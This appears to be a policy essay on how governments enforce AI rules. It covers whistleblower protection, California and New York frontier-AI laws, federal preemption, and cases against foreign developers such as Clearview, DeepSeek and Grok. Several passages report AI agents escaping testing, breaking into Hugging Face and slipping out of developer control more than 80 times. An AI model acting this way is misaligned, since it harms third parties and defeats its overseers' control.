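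Protecting whistleblowers can also lead to false reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants, acting as employees, could report misconduct and others decided whether to investigate. When employees could qualify for protection just by stating a belief that misconduct had occurred, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made investigators less willing to act, which weakened deterrence. Requiring some factual basis for protection reduced the problem.

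Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers informants a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, California's maximum fine of $1m would earn an informant at most $300,000, which is little compared with the earnings from a career at a leading AI company. In Europe, 10% of a €300m fine would be €30m.

### When the alternatives are weak too

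In some countries the courts are as slow or as distrusted as the regulator. India has more than 50 million pending cases, so a company there could break a rule for years before a judge heard the case. But courts sometimes act unexpectedly. In Kenya the High Court halted a national digital identity scheme in 2020 until the government created proper rules, and in 2021 it ruled the launch of the identity card illegal because nobody had assessed the risks to people's data. The government later introduced a similar scheme under another name. The rulings concerned databases more than AI, but the second shows that campaigners can enforce a requirement to assess risks if a court will hear people who have not yet suffered harm.

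Legal protection from dismissal does little for people who fear violence. South Africa has had a whistleblower law since 2000, but in 2021 gunmen killed Babita Deokaran, a health official who had questioned suspicious payments at a hospital near Johannesburg. Where informants fear violence, anonymity matters more than the right to sue, and they may be safer sending evidence to a journalist, a foreign regulator or the developer's head office abroad.

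Rewards for informants can work even where people distrust the state, but only while the state pays them. In December 2016 Nigeria's government promised informants up to 5% of any stolen public money it recovered. Within four months a tip led investigators to about $43m in cash in a Lagos flat. The informant's lawyer then complained publicly that the government had not paid the reward. The informant had a weak claim because the promise was based on government policy, not a statute. Other potential informants could see what happened. An independent fund that paid by a fixed formula would make the promise more credible.

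### American states as a second enforcer

In the United States, state attorneys general are the main alternative when the federal government does not act. California and New York have both given their attorneys general power over the largest AI developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
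| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can the public report incidents? | Yes | Yes |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Only the attorney general | The attorney general |

In both New York and California, members of the public cannot sue if the attorney general ignores them. The New York office can write further rules and can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement. The details for New York come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and from IRMI, and those for California come from Goodwin (2025) and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

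California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026, in the first public accusation under the law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of that ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. No public case under SB 53 seems to have followed, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected the complaint or never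 looked at it. The dispute also shows that a company can weaken its own safety rules by wording them vaguely.

SB 53 did not help when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The law counts a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident only if it happens outside testing and significantly increases catastrophic risk. Most of the other categories require death or injury, and legislators had narrowed some of them to incidents that cause actual harm. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to extend it to models in training and testing.

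California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws against OpenAI. He sent the company a subpoena in the autumn and sued on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents on more than 80 occasions. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and that the lawsuit singles it out for something every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet.

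Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 together. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies may matter more than the penalties.

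Bonta's office still depends on insiders for information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office does not know how many attacks there have been, because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and that it has appealed to anyone with information. The office has asked for $4.3m for its work under SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. California also has a financial reason to be lenient with the industry, because AI investment has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit suggests that this has not stopped a separately elected attorney general from acting.

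Eight other states had sued OpenAI on 14 October under their own consumer laws, mainly over harm to children but also over the escapes from testing. Seven of their attorneys general were Republicans. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, notes that the lawsuits draw on chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, and that the states want local juries to hear the cases. In a country where people judge findings by party, a case that officials from both parties support should be harder to dismiss as politics. The cases will soon be tested by a change of party in two of the eight states, because Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

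### Washington's attempt to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. It made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and directed the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge them. The task force started in January 2026. An internal memo said it would argue that state laws are illegal, unconstitutionally regulate trade between states or conflict with existing federal rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. (A separate Justice Department group, which Dille (2026) describes in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, coordinates the department's own enforcement.)

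The Justice Department's AI task force cannot cancel a state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airlines and car emissions, where Congress passed statutes that displaced state law. The administration can succeed only if it wins in court or the state gives up first.

Colorado gave up much of its 2024 AI law before any court ruled on it. The law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law compelled discrimination (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, since the governor had expressed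 doubts about the original law when he signed it and the state had already delayed it.

A White House letter apparently stopped a Utah AI bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state's Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce it.

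Congress could settle the matter, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants to allow state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bill would leave generally applicable laws alone, so lawsuits under consumer law, like those against OpenAI, may be harder for Washington to stop than lawsuits under laws written for AI.

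### Do many enforcers make a mess?

Companies object that having many enforcers leads to many different rules. American states passed 131 AI laws in 2025, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said at a debate in December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He added that small businesses suffer most and might leave the strictest states, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

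Some of these differences are inconvenient but not contradictory. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. If one rule requires what another forbids, a legislature or a court has to resolve the conflict. Several enforcers may also punish a company repeatedly for one mistake, or each may do nothing because it expects another to act.

The main argument for keeping several enforcers is that a single one is easier to capture or stop. In the earlier example of the skipped risk assessment, a developer complied only if its chance of paying the fine was above 13.3%. One authority with a 10% chance of making it pay is not enough. If a second authority has the same chance and decides independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, so the developer complies. The gain disappears if the same lobbying or the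 same president can stop both. A state attorney general, whom the president cannot dismiss, therefore adds more than a second federal agency would.

Trahan's proposal is a reasonable compromise, since a national minimum would remove the weakest rules without stopping states from going further. Somebody would still have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one. If Congress gave that decision to a federal agency, the president could use the agency against state laws he disliked. Leaving the decision to the courts would be safer, though companies would wait longer for an answer.

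## How can a country enforce its rules against a foreign AI developer?

California could sue OpenAI because the company has its offices, staff and money there. Most countries host no leading AI developer, so a developer may have nothing on their territory for a court to seize. To enforce a rule, these countries have to control something else the developer wants, usually access to customers.

### €100m in fines and nothing collected

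Clearview AI, a New York company, says it has copied more than 60 billion images from the internet. It sells police forces a tool that finds a person's photos from a picture of their face. European data protection authorities consider this illegal, partly because the people in the pictures never agreed to it. Greece, Italy and France each fined Clearview €20m in 2022. France added €5.2m in May 2023 because the company had not complied with its order, according to Willkie's *France imposes overdue GDPR penalty payment of €5.2 million upon Clearview AI* (2023). The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5m in September 2024 and threatened up to €5.1m more, Fortune (2024) reports. Together, these sums come to about €100m.

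By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of it, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). Greece tried to deliver its penalty notice through its consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. The Greek authorities could not collect the fine because Clearview does no business in Europe and no treaty obliges the United States to collect it for them. A Greek official said the authorities had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and did not expect payment.

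Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to help notify Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). That help now depends on an agency controlled by President Trump, who has called EU fines on American technology companies discriminatory, according to Anadolu's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*.

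Britain has not settled whether its privacy law applies to Clearview. Its regulator fined the company £7.5m in May 2022, but a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator in October 2025. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that Clearview's appeal against that decision came before the Court of Appeal in October 2026. Clearview argues that its work for foreign police forces falls outside British privacy law.

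American claimants did better against Clearview, which could not ignore a court in its own country. They sued under laws including the Illinois biometric privacy law, and in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives them a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52m.

European authorities have tried to pressure people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned local organisations that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and began examining whether the company's directors were personally liable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could in theory lead to prison for executives, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. An executive who feared arrest would have to avoid travelling to Europe, which might matter more than a fine the company never pays.

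Shutting Clearview out of the European market would achieve little, since it says it has no customers there. It can collect Europeans' photos without selling anything in Europe. Shutting a company out of a market works better when its product is a chatbot, because most of the people a chatbot could harm are its users.

### What is within reach?

A state can usually choose between several kinds of pressure, and each has a cost.

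| What the state can reach | What it costs the state | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Local offices and assets | Companies may invest elsewhere | It closes the office or serves the country from abroad |
| Users and payments | People lose a service they value | It offers the service free, or users pay with foreign cards |
| App stores and networks | Blocking can hit lawful services | It keeps its website open, or users disguise their location |
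| Public purchasing | Public services may get worse or dearer tools | It gives up the contracts |
| Domestic firms that deploy the model | Local businesses bear the cost of compliance | Its contracts pass the legal risk to those firms |

The **local assets** a country seizes can belong to a related company. In a 2024 dispute over illegal content, Elon Musk's social network X closed its Brazilian office and had no legal representative in the country. The Supreme Court blocked X for almost six weeks and took money from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. X then paid its fines and appointed a representative. It would be harder to enforce rules against a developer with no other business in the country.

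A government can forbid banks to process **payments** to a foreign company, as Norway does with unlicensed gambling sites, but this gives it little control over a chatbot that is free to use.

App stores are easier to influence because Apple and Google have business to lose in most countries. South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its chatbot in February 2025. The app returned in late April after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms. Blocking a website requires internet providers to cooperate and can cut off other services by mistake. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated football streams cut off Google Drive for several hours.

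A country can use **public purchasing** to enforce its rules without a new law or a foreign court. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. The ban caused the government little disruption because it could use other chatbots, but it probably had little effect on DeepSeek either.

**Domestic firms** that use a model are the easiest to inspect and fine. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that states can regulate these firms without international help. They expect many competing firms to use AI, so no single company should be able to dominate the regulator. Firms that obey the rules will also want their rivals to obey them. Regulating domestic firms would also work for DeepSeek's freely available models, which a local company can run on its own computers even if the official app disappears.

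When a state can't collect a fine, a profit-seeking developer will still comply if

chance of losing the market × profit from the market > cost of complying.

Suppose a country brings a developer €10m in profit and the developer sees a 60% chance of exclusion. It would then spend up to €6m to stay. In a country a quarter of that size, it would spend only €1.5m. If the required change costs €4m, the larger country gets its way and the smaller one doesn't. A smaller country therefore needs to ask for cheaper changes or find partners. (All these figures are invented.)

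### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, but a fine it imposed later was overturned. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI soon added a privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The service was back by the end of April.

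In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15m and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. A Rome court annulled both on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under European data protection law, the lead authority for a company that operates across borders is the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have handed its unfinished case to the Irish authority, as other authorities had done. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

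OpenAI had created the Irish subsidiary four days after the data leak, PPC Land reports, but the court made no finding about its motive. Whatever its motive, a company can change its regulator during a case by opening an office elsewhere. The group noyb calculated that by September 2025 Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. Many of those fines were under appeal, and the companies have assets in Ireland, so the state may still collect the money.

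Ireland's regulator has also changed companies' behaviour without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It resumed the plan almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop.

DeepSeek had much less reason to cooperate with the Garante. In January 2025 it told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to Garante Privacy. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Italian stores, but people who already had it could still use it, and the website stayed open. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante had no legal power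 to make internet providers block the site for a privacy breach, although such powers existed for pirated films and illegal gambling.

Later that year DeepSeek did cooperate with another Italian regulator. The competition and consumer authority, AGCM, had objected that DeepSeek did not properly warn users that its answers could be false (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek has no office outside China, but it attended a hearing and promised to add warnings and terms of use in Italian within 90 days. It also promised to reduce the number of false answers, which is much harder to check. Adding a warning is easy, whereas satisfying the privacy authority might have required DeepSeek to change how it stores and uses data.

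### Kenya, Brazil and Grok

Kenya was able to stop a foreign company because it needed people and equipment in the country. Worldcoin, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scanned people's irises and gave them cryptocurrency worth about $50. In May 2023 the data protection commissioner told it to stop, but scanning continued until the interior ministry suspended the project in August. By then more than 300,000 Kenyans had signed up.

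In May 2025 the High Court ruled that Worldcoin had collected the data unlawfully. The company had not properly assessed the risks, and the court did not accept consent obtained with a payment. The court ordered the company to delete the data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision. Kenyan officials could stop the scanning devices because they were in Kenya, but it is harder for them to confirm that a company has deleted every copy of the data from computers abroad.

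Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, a few weeks after Meta agreed to a similar pause in Europe. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil. On 30 August the authority let Meta resume training after the company promised to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the accounts of people under 18.

The threatened fine was 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, or roughly $3.3m a year, which Meta could easily have paid. The company probably cared more about launching its chatbot in one of its largest markets, which it did that October. Users also got less protection than they might have, since Meta could still train on an adult's posts unless the person objected.

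The quickest international response was to Grok, which people used around the start of 2026 to turn photos of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images that spread on X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. X soon announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised further safeguards.

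The blocks probably helped, but they were not the only cause. Britain and California opened investigations in the same week, and advertisers and app stores had their own reasons to worry. Users in Indonesia and Malaysia could also get round the blocks with a VPN, which makes a person appear to be in another country.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had fined X €120m the previous month for other breaches, and Musk responded by calling for the EU to be abolished. Help Net Security described the Grok investigation in August without mentioning a decision. A formal case is slower than blocking a service, but it gives the company a chance to answer and can end in a penalty that courts will uphold.

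Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026) reports that the ban has taken effect. Banning the systems themselves should make cases easier to prove, because a regulator can test what an app produces without waiting for a victim to complain.

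### Why did some cases succeed?

| Case | What the authority could reach | Did the company want the market? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview in the EU | Almost nothing | Apparently not | No fines paid by April 2025 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Access to users | Yes | Changes within weeks, but a court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek's privacy case in Italy | The app, but not the website | Not enough to comply | App withdrawn, website still open |
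| DeepSeek's warnings in Italy | Few assets or none | Enough to make cheap changes | Promised warnings in Italian |
| Worldcoin in Kenya | Scanning sites and equipment | Yes | Scanning stopped, and a court ordered deletion |
| Meta in Brazil | A local company and millions of users | Yes | Notices, easier objections and protection for children's accounts |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Internet access | Yes | New restrictions within days |

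The authorities usually succeeded when they controlled something the company wanted. Several European authorities collected nothing from Clearview even though they agreed it had broken the law. Public anger probably sped up the response to Grok, but DeepSeek agreed to add its warnings without a comparable outcry.

These cases are well known, and regulators may never have announced the ones in which a foreign company ignored their letters. In the successful cases, the authorities also mostly asked for changes that were easy to make, such as notices, filters and ways to object. None of them made a developer abandon a model or allow officials to test one before its release.

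Public trust in the authority seems to have made little difference to the companies. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the ChatGPT ban disproportionate, but OpenAI still made the changes. In Kenya, the company ignored the data protection commissioner but had to heed the ministry that could shut down its scanning sites.

Trust matters more when users have to cooperate. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians searched more often for tools to bypass blocks after the ChatGPT ban. People who think a ban protects them may be less likely to do this than people who suspect censorship. Trust in the courts also matters, because a group that expects a fair hearing is more likely to bring a case like the one in Kenya.

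### Should smaller states try to control the most powerful models?

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks that states without a leading developer should concentrate on how AI is used. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and enforcing it against the leading developers is politically risky. International agreements cannot bind a US government that considers control over its own AI industry essential. Europe could regulate foreign technology companies when few politicians in Washington paid attention, but many now pay attention to AI. Leicht even thinks that trying to constrain the leading developers through domestic rules is counterproductive.

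Most of the cases above fit his view, because they changed how a company offered a service but did not affect its most powerful models. Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions suggests that governments already regulate mainly the firms that use, buy or distribute AI.

But a state cannot prevent every danger by regulating users. A hospital that checks a model's medical advice can still be attacked by someone abroad who uses the same model to break into its computers. Hacker and colleagues therefore want states to influence developers by writing technical standards together. Each national standards body usually has one vote, so a small country can have more influence there than through a law it cannot enforce abroad. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act. However, the standards for high-risk systems were already late, and large companies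 can afford to send more experts to the committees that write them.

Governments could also buy together. In the earlier example, a small country could make a developer spend at most €1.5m. If four such countries refused to buy from the developer unless it made the change, and it saw the same 60% chance of losing all four markets, it would spend up to €6m, which is more than the €4m the change would cost. The developer could break up the group by offering one government a discount. Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether purchasing power would be worth the investment, and none of the cases above tested it.

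Shared evaluations seem more practical. If ten countries need to know whether a model writes dangerous code or gives poor answers in a regional language, one team can test it for all of them. The countries still need access to the model, but they can buy it if the model has been released as a product. Schwab and colleagues think such states cannot write binding treaties for the leading developers on their own, but can build the practical systems that international agreements will need. They also cite Chatham House's prediction that serious coordination will come only after an AI crisis has crossed borders. If that is right, countries that already share test methods and contacts could act faster when the crisis comes.

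Leicht's advice is a good starting point for a country with a small budget, because such a country can enforce rules on local firms now. It is less convincing for the EU, whose AI Office has already made OpenAI and Anthropic answer formal questions. It is not yet clear whether the Office can make either company change a model, which would be harder.

### One model, different paperwork

The EU has often influenced other countries because companies chose to follow its rules everywhere, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". To comply with Europe's data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and asking for consent. After paying for the better system, they had little reason to maintain a worse one for other countries.

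In an argument that Schwab and colleagues discuss, Christoph says European AI rules may spread less to other countries because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add risk assessments and other documents only for European customers. Suppose the model costs €500m to train and the European documents cost €2m. Extending the documents to other countries would not reduce the training cost, so the developer has no strong reason to extend them.

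Companies have already limited some changes to particular countries. DeepSeek promised Italian terms of use for people with Italian internet addresses, which AGCM noted would be its first national version of the site. X made Grok itself behave differently between countries by blocking some image functions only where they were illegal, although it applied another restriction worldwide.

Rules that require changes to the model itself could spread further. If a developer has to remove a dangerous ability during training, selling the safer model everywhere may be cheaper than training two. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's argument that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the whole model and will therefore become a worldwide minimum for the companies that signed. Christoph accepts that this could happen with the most advanced models, but only if the EU specifies its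 requirements early enough. A developer that has finished training may find it cheaper to add a filter for Europe.

Other countries should therefore check whether they are benefiting from European rules. A regulator in Ghana or Chile could ask a developer for the risk assessment it prepared for the EU, and ask whether the model sold locally has the same safeguards. This would be much cheaper than demanding a new assessment, and if the developer refused, the regulator would know what to investigate.

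### When a government blocks its critics

A government that can block a dangerous chatbot can also block one that embarrasses it. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted Grok six months later to protect women and children, and both governments had previously blocked political or critical websites.

Nigeria suspended Twitter, now X, in June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post by the president. The government lifted the ban seven months later and said that Twitter had agreed to register locally, pay tax and appoint a representative. A regional court ruled in July 2022 that the ban had violated freedom of expression, but the ban had ended six months earlier. The government had also obtained much of what it wanted by then, so the ruling may do little to discourage another ban.

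Enforcing rules through local offices and app stores carries a similar danger. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia. A law that forces developers to keep employees in the country makes honest enforcement easier, but it also makes it easier for an abusive government to threaten those employees.

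The gap in Italian law that frustrated the Garante would therefore be valuable in a country with a less honest government. Parliament could close it narrowly by allowing blocks only for listed harms, such as sexual images of children, and keeping insults to officials off the list. The law could require a judge to approve each order before it took effect, or within two days in an emergency. It could also require each order to name the exact service and expire after 30 days unless renewed, and let users as well as the company challenge it.

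These limits work only if judges can refuse the government. Where they can't, lawmakers would do better to rely on fines for local firms and conditions on public contracts, and not to let any official block a whole service. Some foreign developers would then escape the rules, but the government would have one less way to silence its critics.
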